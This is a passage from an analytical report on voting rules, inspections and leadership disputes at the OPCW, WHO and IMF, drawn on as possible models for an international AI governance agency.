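| 12 hours after the Council receives the request | The Council loses its chance to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The Director-General sends the request to the accused state |
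| 12 hours after landing | The accused state must have started recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours after landing | Last moment for the accused state to propose a different boundary for the site |
| 36 hours after landing | The accused state must have brought the team to the boundary |
| 108 hours after landing | The accused state must let the team inside |
| Up to 84 hours later | The inspection ends, unless the accused state agrees to extend it |

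The Council's deliberations may not delay the inspection, so the team prepares to travel while the Council is still deciding. Even so, a state that uses all the time allowed can keep inspectors outside for five days (120 hours) after receiving the request. Once they are inside, the state may cover equipment and withhold papers that have nothing to do with the Convention. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

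The accusing state may send an observer. The accused state can turn the observer away, but the inspectors will record the refusal in their report. That report goes to every member, and the Council then considers whether the accused state broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay part of the cost of the inspection.

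### Votes to stop an inspection and votes to approve one

The Council may stop a challenge inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. This requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members, which is 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both have seats, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them vote against stopping it, abstain or miss the meeting, because that leaves no more than 30 votes to stop it. If neither has a seat, all 41 can vote and the number needed rises to eleven.

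The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force, has the opposite default. An inspection would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 states on its Executive Council, which would have 96 hours to consider a request. Any 22 members could therefore block an inspection by abstaining, since only 29 would be left to vote for it. Negotiators settled on 30 in a late bargain with China, which had wanted to make approval harder.

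| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Result if nobody votes | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Time the Council has | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Votes required | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it |
| Smallest group that can prevent the inspection | 31, all voting to stop it | 22, who may simply abstain |
| Smallest group that can make sure it happens | 9 to 11, who may simply abstain | 30, all voting for it |

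If an accused government's allies abstain rather than vote against an inspection, they help it under the test-ban rule but not under the chemical weapons rule. Suppose a third of each council favours an inspection, a third opposes it and a third abstains. The test-ban inspection would be blocked, but the chemical weapons inspection would go ahead, since even 30 votes against it would not be enough to stop it.

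The test-ban negotiators reversed the default for inspections already under way. An inspection continues after the team's progress report, due within 25 days, unless a majority of all the Council's members votes to end it. Apparently, states were willing to let an inspection finish even though they would not accept one automatically. A new treaty could likewise set the default separately for each stage.

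### Why no state has asked for one

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention came into force in 1997, although governments have often accused one another of breaking it. In 2018, after somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, Britain accused Russia of making the Novichok nerve agent involved. Britain asked the OPCW to identify the substance but did not ask it to inspect a Russian site.

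The most likely explanation is that the accuser carries most of the risk. It has to disclose the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. Five days is long enough to clean a small laboratory, and an inspection that finds nothing would greatly strengthen the accused state's claim of innocence. The accused state can also demand an inspection of the accuser's military sites in return.

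The Convention makes an inspection very hard to stop. But even if inspectors find something, the Council needs 28 votes to decide that a state has broken the rules, so fourteen friendly or cautious members can block the decision. A government with good evidence may therefore prefer to publish it rather than request an inspection.

Members can also use milder procedures instead of a challenge inspection. Under Article IX a member can ask another for an explanation, directly or through the Council, and the other must answer within ten days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council may ask the Director-General to convene a group of experts. Governments had less need of a challenge inspection in Syria because special rules adopted by the Council in 2013 let the secretariat visit sites that other members had identified.

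Syria is evidence against the argument that no member has requested an inspection because the procedure's existence deters cheating. Bashar al-Assad's government told the OPCW in 2013 that it had chemical weapons at 26 locations, and the organisation has reason to believe there were another 100 sites, according to AP (2026). Any member could have demanded an inspection of any of them. But Syria was at war and had Russia's protection, so the procedure might still deter a less desperate government.

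Each year without a request probably makes the first request a more serious accusation. A new organisation could avoid this by having its secretariat choose some sites for short-notice visits every year, perhaps at random, so that an inspection would not in itself imply guilt.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. Three years later, with a year of his first term left, the Conference reappointed him by acclamation for a second term running until May 2005. The United States turned against him well before that term was due to end. *Judgment No. 2232*, the Administrative Tribunal's ruling on his later complaint, describes the campaign against him in detail.

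On 28 February 2002 the American representative at the OPCW criticised Bustani's management and asked him to resign. On 1 April the State Department published its complaints, which included poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale. Bustani has long said that the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the Convention, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country while Washington was building a case for war. He also alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

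On 21 March the United States asked the Council to call for Bustani's resignation. The motion needed 28 votes but received 17, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then requested a special session of the Conference. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions.

Support for removing Bustani was not much greater in the Conference than it had been in the Council. The Council motion won 77 per cent of the votes cast for or against, more than enough to pass under the Conference's rule. In the Conference, fewer than half of the 98 states that voted or abstained supported the dismissal, so it would have failed under the Council's rule. Bustani would have kept his job if 18 of the 43 abstainers had voted no.

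Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the Tribunal lacked jurisdiction because the dismissal was a political decision by its highest organ. It also argued that the Director-General was not a member of staff, since the rules describe staff as people under his authority. It added that the Conference had renewed his term only because nobody else was available, and that a loss of confidence in the head endangered the whole organisation.

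The Administrative Tribunal rejected these arguments in July 2003. It held that ending an international official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the reasons are political and the organisation's highest body makes it. The Tribunal found nothing wrong with the way the Conference had convened. But it called the stated reasons "extremely vague", and held that a power to dismiss the head at will would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". It accepted that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify dismissal, but only after the head had defended himself before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had no such hearing.

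The Tribunal set aside the dismissal and awarded Bustani his pay up to May 2005, 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in costs. He had asked for a million euros for moral injury and planned to give it to the OPCW's work in developing countries. The Tribunal did not rule on whether the Conference had misused its authority under American pressure, because its other findings were enough to decide the case. The judgment is therefore not evidence for or against Bustani's account of Iraq.

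*Casenote*, a commentary on the ruling, points out a difficulty that the Tribunal's reasoning does not resolve. The head of an international organisation is an employee, but the job is also political. Labour law protects employees from dismissal without cause, but it is less helpful when member states no longer trust the person who represents them.

The judgment gives a future head more assurance of compensation than of keeping the job. It came almost fifteen months after the dismissal, when the OPCW already had a new Director-General, and Bustani did not ask for his job back. The OPCW had to pay the damages from funds contributed by all its members, including those that had voted to keep him. A government that wanted to remove an inconvenient head could easily accept such an outcome.

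A treaty would protect a head better if it set conditions that had to be met before dismissal. It could list the permitted grounds, require a hearing before an independent panel, and calculate the required majority from all members rather than only those voting. The last condition would have kept Bustani in office without the need for a court.

But the OPCW's argument about confidence deserves some weight. A head can be bad at the job without committing misconduct, and an inspectorate cannot send out teams if its largest funders stop paying. A member loses its vote in the OPCW only when it owes two full years of contributions, so a rich state could do serious damage by withholding money long before it lost its vote. A reasonable compromise would allow dismissal for poor performance, but only with written reasons, a hearing and the votes of a majority of all members.

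### How the secretariat gained the power to name attackers

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but its mandate did not cover identifying who had used them, which diplomats call attribution. In 2015 the UN Security Council gave that task to a joint team from the UN and the OPCW. The team blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017, according to the disarmament website The Trench.

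Britain, the United States and nine other countries then asked for a special session of the Conference. It was the first held at a member's request since 2002, the year Bustani was dismissed, according to a British ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018). A single veto had defeated the states that wanted attribution when they tried the Security Council, but in the Conference they could win with two-thirds of the votes cast.

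The Conference adopted the main decision on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24. Another 26 states abstained, according to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a review of that year's events. The yes votes came to only 42 per cent of the membership. Opponents had proposed five amendments, but the roll calls in the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) show that at least 76 states voted against each.

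The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, required the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria wherever the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used. Outside Syria, the Director-General may help to identify an attacker only if the state where the attack happened asks for help. A government that uses chemical weapons on its own territory is unlikely to ask, so the general power is much weaker than the one for Syria.

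Russia objected that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is "one of the most important elements of that competency". Iran argued that the Convention gives neither the Director-General nor the secretariat any right to assign responsibility. Opponents of the decision concluded that members would have to amend the Convention first. According to McLeish, supporters replied that attribution already fell within the Convention's scope. They could cite the Conference's power to decide any question under the Convention, its duty to review compliance, and a passage in the Verification Annex on reporting information about the origin of the weapons used.

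The argument about the Security Council is weak. A report that names an attacker is not coercion, because governments still have to decide how to respond. If blaming a state were coercion, the OPCW could hardly tell its members that a government had hidden part of its stockpile.

Russia and Iran had a better case that the change required an amendment. The passage in the Annex concerns clues to where a chemical came from, such as impurities in a sample, but the secretariat's investigators went considerably further and named the Syrian air force brigade whose aircraft had dropped a bomb. The choice of procedure decided the result. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members and fails if a single state votes against it, so Russia or Syria could have blocked it alone. Supporters of attribution treated the change as an ordinary decision, which needed only two-thirds of those voting.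 Negotiators who expect to give inspectors the power to attribute attacks would avoid years of argument by writing it into the original treaty.

Syria's government and its allies also called the process political. The earlier joint team's findings count somewhat against this, since it had blamed the armed group Islamic State, as well as the government, for attacks, in Islamic State's case at two places.

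### The budget that failed by one vote

Opponents of attribution next tried to deny it funding. In October 2018 the secretariat presented the Council with a draft 2019 budget that included the cost of the new investigators. The secretariat also asked for better computer security. That April, according to the Dutch defence minister, Dutch intelligence had caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters, preparing to break into its networks.

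The Council voted 27 to 5 for the budget, with 8 abstentions, one vote short of the 28 needed. By opposing or abstaining, 13 members had blocked the work of an organisation with 193. One of the Council's 41 members is not in the count, and its yes vote would have been enough.

In November the Conference passed the budget by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. China and Russia proposed that the Council convene a working group to review the plans for attribution. This would have returned the matter to the Council, where they found it easiest to resist, and the Conference rejected the proposal by 82 votes to 30.

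### Suspending Syria's rights

The secretariat set up its Investigation and Identification Team in 2019. In April 2020 the team reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine dropped through the roof of a hospital. The standard is lower than the proof a criminal court would want. The decision the team's work led to, the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), sets out what happened after that:

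1. On 9 July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks, declare any weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration.
2. The Council decided at the same meeting that, if Syria failed, it would recommend action to the Conference.
3. On 14 October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of these things.
4. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, to stand for the Council and to hold office in either.

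Governments made the political decisions, but only after the secretariat's investigators had publicly named the attacker. A government friendly to the attacker could still vote no, but it had to do so despite this finding.

Under Article XII of the Convention, the Conference may suspend a state that fails to comply with the Council's request, but it acts on the Council's recommendation. Fourteen Council members could therefore have protected Syria by blocking that recommendation. The Council held this difficult vote only once, in July, when it promised to make the recommendation if Syria did not meet the conditions. It left the Director-General to report whether Syria had met them, so Syria's allies did not get another chance to gather fourteen states after the deadline.

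The Conference adopted the French-led proposal by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021). It was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights. Russia, China and Syria voted against. Russia's ambassador to the UN said the Western aim was "all about regime change". Iran's delegation to the OPCW again called the investigators' mandate illegal in its *Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Britain's representative called the decision a measured response.

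| Decision | Organ | For | Against | Abstaining | Yes votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002: calls on Bustani to resign | Council | 17 | 5 | 18 | 28 | Failed |
| April 2002: dismisses Bustani | Conference | 48 | 7 | 43 | 37 | Passed |
| June 2018: lets the secretariat name attackers | Conference | 82 | 24 | 26 | 71 | Passed |
| October 2018: approves the 2019 budget | Council | 27 | 5 | 8 | 28 | Failed |
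| November 2018: approves the 2019 budget | Conference | 99 | 27 | 18 | 84 | Passed |
| April 2021: suspends Syria's rights | Conference | 87 | 15 | 34 | 68 | Passed |

Both proposals that failed in the Council would have passed under the Conference's rule, and all four that passed in the Conference would have failed under the Council's. Most states without a strong interest in a dispute abstain, and abstentions count against a proposal only in the Council. As a result, the Conference has often acted when the Council has not, although a small board is usually expected to act more readily than a large assembly.

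Counting only members present and voting let the membership overrule the states protecting Syria, but it also let one powerful government remove a head whom the Council had declined to remove. A designer who wanted only the first result could keep that rule for findings about states and count all members in decisions about the head.

The suspension was a mild penalty. The Convention does not allow the OPCW to expel a member, so Syria kept its seat and could still attend and submit documents. It also remained bound by all its obligations. The penalty did not change the behaviour of Assad's government, which obstructed the secretariat until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The Council said in the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) that the obstruction had lasted more than eleven years.

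### How Syria got its vote back

Syria's new government promised to cooperate. Arias visited Damascus in February 2025, and from March his teams collected samples, interviewed former weapons experts and obtained documents that the secretariat had not seen in a decade. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that the teams had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, AP reported. On 15 June Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, munitions and storage sites that Assad's officials had left out.

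The terms of the suspension did not fit this situation. In 2021 the Conference had decided that Syria would recover its rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed every measure the Council had requested. A government that had never used chemical weapons now had to resolve all the gaps its predecessor had left, and in some cases the people who knew the answers had presumably fled. Until it did so, it was cooperating with the OPCW without a vote there.

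On 28 November 2025 the Conference authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made", a much looser test than completing every measure (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The change also meant that Syria would not have to wait for the Conference's next annual session. Taha's *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that the Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, citing a "change in circumstances", on a proposal sponsored by Qatar and 66 other states.

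Syria had still not met the original condition. Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 issues the secretariat had raised about Syria's declaration remained open on 29 June. He supports the decision, pointing out that Syria's obligations remain in place, that inspections continue, and that restoring its vote does not affect anyone's criminal responsibility for the attacks. On the same day the Council approved arrangements for verifying and destroying some of the weapons that had come to light.

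The case for leniency towards Syria is strong, because a new government that opens its predecessor's secret sites needs some reward, and restoring its vote in The Hague is a small concession. But the OPCW has given up its only formal penalty while most of the questions remain unanswered, and it would have to start the process again if cooperation stopped. The Council could have restored the rights in stages, for instance by returning the vote first and keeping Syria off the Council until it had resolved the remaining issues.

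The Conference said its decision "does not create any precedent for the future". Another suspended state will probably cite the decision anyway, because it shows that member states can, with two-thirds of the votes cast, replace a technical condition for lifting a penalty with a political judgement.

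## The World Health Organization: a head elected by all members and review without penalties

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the UN agency that sets health standards and coordinates the response to disease outbreaks. It relies on governments to report those outbreaks, has no right to inspect, and cannot punish a state that hides one. In 2017 its full membership chose its head in a contested election for the first time. The head can declare an international emergency without a vote by the member states. The United States, long one of WHO's largest funders, left in January 2026.

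### What the Assembly and the Board control

Each member has one vote in the World Health Assembly, which meets every year. Under the constitution in WHO's *Basic documents* (2020), the Assembly sets policy, approves the budget, appoints the Director-General and elects the states that sit on the Executive Board. It can also adopt conventions by a two-thirds vote, but these bind only the states that later accept them. Its regulations, which cover subjects such as stopping the spread of disease, bind every member that does not reject them within a set period.

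The Board carries out the Assembly's decisions, prepares its work and nominates the head. The Assembly elects 34 states to it for three years, with at least three from each of WHO's six regions, and each state sends one person with technical qualifications in health. According to WHO's manual, the Assembly clarified in 1998 that these people represent their governments, so they are not independent experts. Many current members are health ministers. Britain sends its chief medical officer and Costa Rica sends a diplomat from its mission in Geneva, according to the list in KEI's *WHO Director-General elections* (2026).

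Unlike the IAEA Statute, the WHO constitution reserves no Executive Board seats for powerful states, but a region can reserve them informally. Cullinan (2026), in *WHO Executive Board Adopts Process for Election of Next Director General*, reports that the European region gives Britain and France, as permanent members of the Security Council, a seat for three years out of every six. Russia, also a permanent member from the region, gets no reserved turn. It competed for a seat in May 2026, lost to Georgia and accused Britain of depriving it of a place.

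### From one nominee to three

The Board used to send the Assembly a single candidate for Director-General, and the Assembly's approval was "essentially a rubber stamp", according to the Star-Advertiser's *Ethiopia’s Tedros to be next leader of U.N. health agency*. This changed after a dispute over whether the post should rotate among the six regions, only three of which had produced a head. From 2006 some regional groups demanded rotation and others firmly refused, as *Resolutions of the World Health Organization on the Election of the Director-General* (2013) explains. Opponents argued that rotation would shrink the pool of good candidates, according to WHO's *Interim progress report of the Working Group* (2011). In 2012 the Assembly agreed as a compromise that the post would not rotate but the Board would normally nominate three people.

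WHO's *Process for the election of the Director-General*, the handbook for the 2022 election, sets out the steps:

1. Any member may propose candidates, who need not be its own nationals.
2. The Board removes anyone it agrees is unqualified. If more than five remain, it cuts the list to five by secret ballot.
3. The Board interviews the remaining candidates in public, then nominates up to three by secret ballot. A nominee needs the votes of a majority of those voting, which is 18 if all 34 members vote.
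4. The Assembly chooses among the nominees by secret ballot, and the number of votes needed falls if nobody wins early on.

In 2017 the Board nominated former Ethiopian health minister Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, David Nabarro of Britain and Sania Nishtar of Pakistan. WHO did not publish the vote count, but *The next WHO director-general is Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus* (Ravelo, 2017) gives figures from a leaked tally.

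| Ballot | Rule | Votes needed | Tedros | Nabarro | Nishtar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Two-thirds of those voting | 124 | 95 | 52 | 38 |
| Second | Two-thirds of those voting | 122 | 121 | 62 | – |
| Third | Majority of all members | 98 | 133 | 50 | – |
| Fourth, if needed | Majority of those voting | – | – | – | – |

Tedros missed victory in the second ballot by one vote, which matches the rumour reported in Global Health NOW's *It's Tedros!* (2017). He already had more than enough support to meet the lower threshold in the third ballot. The WHO vote took almost five hours, including the candidates' speeches, whereas the IAEA's fixed two-thirds threshold had held up Amano's appointment for more than three months. A falling threshold means the winner may have less broad support, but it helps the election reach a result. That seems a good trade for an organisation that may need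 a head in an emergency.

Tedros would probably have won under the old rules too, because he had led both of the Board's ballots that January. In 2022 he was the only candidate for a second term, so the Assembly could again only accept or reject one name.

### The 2027 election

Tedros cannot stand again because a head may serve only two five-year terms. Seven people are competing to succeed him, according to Qazinform's *WHO names candidates for director-general*.

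| Candidate | Proposed by | Background | Is the proposer on the Board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanan Mohammed Al-Kuwari | Qatar | Former health minister who chaired the Board in 2023–24 | No |
| Hanan Balkhy | Saudi Arabia | WHO regional director for the Eastern Mediterranean | Yes |
| Hans Kluge | Belgium | WHO regional director for Europe | No |
| María Neira | Spain | Former head of WHO's work on environmental health | Yes |
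| Budi Gunadi Sadikin | Indonesia | Health minister and former bank chief executive | No |
| Li Song | China | Official of the All-China Women's Federation | Yes |
| Gevorg Tamamyan | Botswana | Armenian specialist in childhood cancer | No |

The Board will narrow the list of candidates at a session from 25 January to 2 February 2027. The Assembly votes in May, and the winner takes office on 16 August. Saudi Arabia, Spain and China can all vote at the Board on their own candidates and those candidates' rivals. Their three votes out of 34 could easily affect the result of a close ballot, though they cannot decide the nominations alone. A stricter rule would require a state that proposes a candidate to abstain.

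WHO is stricter with its own staff. According to WHO's *Frequently asked questions* (2026), staff members who run for Director-General must take special leave once WHO acknowledges their candidacy. Cullinan reports that they receive half pay at first, then full pay if the Board nominates them. Grossi, by contrast, stayed in his post at the IAEA during his UN campaign.

### Whether the election adds legitimacy

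WHO's *Code of Conduct for the Election of the Director-General* lists legitimacy and wider acceptance of the result among its aims. When the Board nominated only one candidate, 34 governments in effect chose the head for all members. Now candidates also need support from governments that have no seat on the Board, and have to answer their questions. UA.News' *Four candidates for WHO director-general answer questions in Geneva* reports that delegates from small island states asked candidates at a forum in November 2026 to reconsider how WHO allocates its resources. allAfrica's *African Ministers to Convene Dialogue With WHO Director-General Candidates in Addis Ababa* (2026) reports that African health and finance ministers arranged their own hearing, on the grounds that African states make up nearly 30 per cent of the membership.

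An open contest also exposes a candidate's record to public scrutiny. During the 2017 campaign, critics accused Tedros of helping to cover up cholera outbreaks while he was health minister, which he denied. The governments voting had good reason to want this argued in public, because the winner would receive their outbreak reports.

The first objection to having all members elect the head is that states can buy votes. The Code tells states not to offer money or other benefits for votes and asks those proposing candidates to disclose aid they gave other members in the previous two years. But it is not legally binding, and the secret ballot makes breaches hard to detect. One benefit of secrecy is that a donor cannot check how a government it paid or threatened voted, so poorer states can take the aid and vote as they like. The drawback is that citizens cannot check how their own governments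 voted either.

Regional blocs can weaken this protection. Under the Code, governments should not announce their votes in advance, but according to The BMJ, every African Union country had backed Tedros before the 2017 ballot. If they all voted for him in the first round, they supplied more than half of his votes in that round.

Campaign promises are a subtler problem, because a candidate can make them without breaking any rule. In the forum's first four sessions, four of the seven candidates answered 63 questions. Donor governments pressed for savings and an end to duplicate programmes, but none of the four named a programme to close. Kluge said that Africa could be making 15 to 20 essential medicines within six years. Li promised more places on expert groups for scientists from Africa and small island states. These may be good policies, but every programme has beneficiaries with a vote,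 so candidates gain by being vague about cuts. Tamamyan pledged, more unusually, to leave after one term if an independent assessment found that he had met less than 80 per cent of his goals.

Donors still have influence even though all members have equal votes. Germany considered proposing a candidate in 2026, and an unnamed WHO source doubted that it could claim the top post while cutting its health funding, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Opens Nominations for Next Director General*. Germany eventually decided not to nominate anyone. The next director general will also have to raise much of the budget from a few governments and foundations.

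The election gives the head a better claim to speak for the members but also creates some pressure to please them. That claim is much less persuasive to a government that pays a large share of the budget and has one vote. A new organisation could keep the election and make the head less dependent on donors by funding more of the budget from compulsory dues.

### How the head declares an emergency

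The main rules on outbreaks are the International Health Regulations, which the Assembly rewrote in 2005 after China concealed the spread of SARS. They let the Director-General declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

Before deciding whether to declare an emergency, the Director-General consults the affected state and an emergency committee of outside experts, whom he picks from a standing roster. The committee only advises. In July 2022, nine members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, and Tedros declared one anyway. No state can veto a declaration, and neither the Board nor the Assembly votes on it.

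This is much more decision-making power than the heads of the IAEA and the OPCW have, and states could accept it partly because using it has few automatic consequences. The head may recommend measures on travel, trade or treatment, but governments may ignore them. An amendment adopted in 2024 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", without making the recommendations binding. Negotiators who wanted an AI agency to issue fast warnings could borrow this arrangement. If a warning automatically stopped a company's training run, governments would probably insist on a vote first.

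### Compliance review without a judge

A state must assess an urgent event within 48 hours and, if it could become an international emergency, notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. WHO may also collect reports from news media, scientists or other governments and ask the state to confirm them. If the state refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other members, but it cannot send a team without the state's permission.

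WHO reviews how states prepare for outbreaks more regularly than how they act during them. Every year each state scores its own laboratories, surveillance and emergency planning. Since 2016 states have also been able to invite a voluntary joint external evaluation, in which foreign and local experts check these capacities together. A good score does little to predict what a government will do in a crisis. The United States did well in its evaluation in 2016 and later recorded more COVID-19 deaths than any other country.

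The 2024 amendments, which took effect in September 2025, created a committee of all the states bound by the regulations to help put them into practice. It must meet at least every two years, and its mandate calls for it to be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive". It can discuss problems and encourage assistance to poorer countries, but it cannot find that a state broke the rules. WHO therefore has only a weak way to gather facts, and it lacks the IAEA Board's power to find a state in breach and the OPCW's power to suspend a state's rights.

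Governments have a reasonable argument for leaving penalties out of the treaty. As with late declarations to the IAEA, penalties could discourage them from coming forward, and a country that reports an outbreak already loses trade and tourism. Many breaches also happen because countries lack laboratories, which a fine would not fix. But other governments can still penalize a country that reports. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa against WHO's advice. An agency collecting reports of AI accidents would have to protect those who report them against penalties from other governments as well as its own.

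### What WHO could establish about COVID-19

WHO first learned of the COVID-19 outbreak from a public notice about pneumonia cases, which its staff found on the website of Wuhan's health authority on 31 December 2019. They asked China for confirmation the next day, and on 3 January China sent details of 44 patients. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome by then, but a scientist in Shanghai first made it public on 11 January, without waiting for official permission.

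So WHO could establish within days that a cluster of unexplained pneumonia existed, but it could not independently check how many people were ill or whether they were infecting one another. On 14 January it repeated the Chinese authorities' preliminary finding that there was no clear evidence of transmission between people. China confirmed such transmission on 20 January, the day WHO staff began a short visit to Wuhan with Chinese consent.

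The emergency committee split when it met on 22 and 23 January, and Tedros waited until 30 January to declare an emergency. The US health department says "critical weeks" were lost because of this delay and that WHO's leaders praised China despite evidence of underreporting, according to WIBC's *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO*. WHO's leaders did praise China publicly, but the Associated Press later obtained recordings in which WHO officials complained privately about how little China was telling them. WHO probably praised China to keep the access it had, since it had no right to more. The IAEA faces a similar choice over Iran.

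An earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had acted on it. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January 2020. It also found that many countries did little in February, after the declaration, when they could still have contained the virus.

WHO has had even less success with the origin of the virus. An international team visited Wuhan in early 2021 but could not obtain all the raw data on early patients, and China rejected a second phase that would have included laboratory audits. In June 2025 WHO's scientific advisers said most of the available evidence supported natural spread from animals. They could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences or information about work at the Wuhan laboratories. No WHO body has ruled on whether China broke its duty to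 notify.

The 2021 panel recommended that WHO gain short-notice access to outbreak sites and the power to publish information without a government's approval. The 2024 amendments did not include a right of access. Inspectors with that right might still have arrived too late in January 2020, but a refusal to admit them would have been evidence.

### The American withdrawal

President Trump ordered the US withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In the order, he blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from member states, according to Colorado Politics' *US officially leaves the World Health Organization* (2026). Officials also complained that no American had ever led WHO. Trump's order also objected to "unfairly onerous" payments and claimed that China contributed nearly 90 per cent less. China's compulsory dues were then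 about 70 per cent of America's, so a gap that large could only come from voluntary donations, which the United States could have cut without leaving.

Those donations made up most of the American money, averaging about $570 million a year compared with $111 million in dues, according to Telegraph India's *US completes exit from WHO, leaving behind $130 million in unpaid dues*. The Assembly sets the dues, but each donor decides whether to give more and usually what the money is for. So even before the withdrawal, the Assembly did not control about 84 per cent of what WHO received from its most powerful member.

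WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on condition that it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed. It later gave the notice but refused to pay. WHO put the debt at about $260.6 million for 2024 and 2025 and said that the withdrawal would not be complete until the United States paid, according to Gazeta.ru's *ВОЗ рассмотрит выход США из организации в мае* (2026). Telegraph India's headline figure is half as large and may cover only one of the two years.

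When the Board discussed the American departure in February 2026, only Israel spoke, in support of the United States. The Board left the question to the Assembly's May session without a recommendation. At the same meeting, it unanimously advised the Assembly to accept Argentina's withdrawal. Apparently the members saw little to gain from a quarrel over the American departure, since neither the Board nor the Assembly could make the United States pay or take part. The Assembly can suspend the vote of a member in arrears, but this does not deter a government that has decided to leave.

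The remaining members had to adjust, and in May 2025 the Assembly approved a 2026–27 budget about a fifth smaller than WHO had first proposed and raised dues by 20 per cent. China has since become the largest payer of dues, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

The Assembly kept its formal authority throughout, but it had less money and one fewer powerful government under that authority. An American withdrawal would hurt an AI agency more, because it would also remove most of the leading developers from the agency's oversight. Tying votes to contributions, as the IMF does, might give a major funder more reason to stay. Negotiators could also require members to give several years' notice before leaving and to pay a deposit in advance. These rules would give the other members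 time to replace the money, but they would not keep the developers under review.

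## The International Monetary Fund and Intelsat: votes weighted by money

The IMF gives more votes to members that put in more money, as Intelsat did. At the IAEA, the OPCW and WHO, each state has one vote, so a coalition of small contributors can outvote the largest funder. The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency and reviews its members' economic policies. Intelsat, founded in 1964, built the first global system of communications satellites.

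The United States has always had the most votes at the IMF and can still veto its biggest decisions. It also started with a majority of the votes at Intelsat, but gave up that majority in 1973. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, proposes copying Intelsat for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

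### How the IMF turns money into votes

Each IMF member has a quota, which determines how much money it must provide, how much it can borrow and how many votes it has (Merling 2023). A member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of its quota. The SDR is a unit whose value depends on five major currencies. Each member also gets basic votes, which are the same number for every member and together make up about 5.5 per cent of all votes. Under the quotas agreed in 2010, the United States has 829,942 votes from its quota and Tuvalu has 25.

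A formula suggests a quota for each country. Half of the formula depends on the size of the country's economy, and the rest mostly on its openness to trade and the variability of its income from abroad. Governments then bargain over the actual quotas. Members also lend the IMF money outside the quota system, but these loans earn them no votes. In 2023, according to Merling, the IMF could lend about $1 trillion, of which $452 billion came from quotas.

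The IMF's assembly is its Board of Governors, on which each of the 191 members has one governor, usually its finance minister or central bank chief. The Board normally meets once a year and has delegated most of its powers to the Executive Board, but it keeps decisions on quotas and membership. The governors' votes are weighted too, so small states have no body in which their votes count equally.

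The Executive Board has 25 directors and, according to the IMF, works full-time in Washington and meets several times a week. In 2020, the United States, China, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Russia and Saudi Arabia each had their own director, and the other members shared directors in groups called constituencies, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020). Two directors then represented 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The region gained a third director in November 2024.

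A director has to cast all of a constituency's votes the same way, even if its members disagree. If the constituency has 3 per cent of the votes, the director cannot cast 2 per cent for a proposal and 1 per cent against. Dissenting members can ask the director to record their objection, but the director still casts their votes with the rest.

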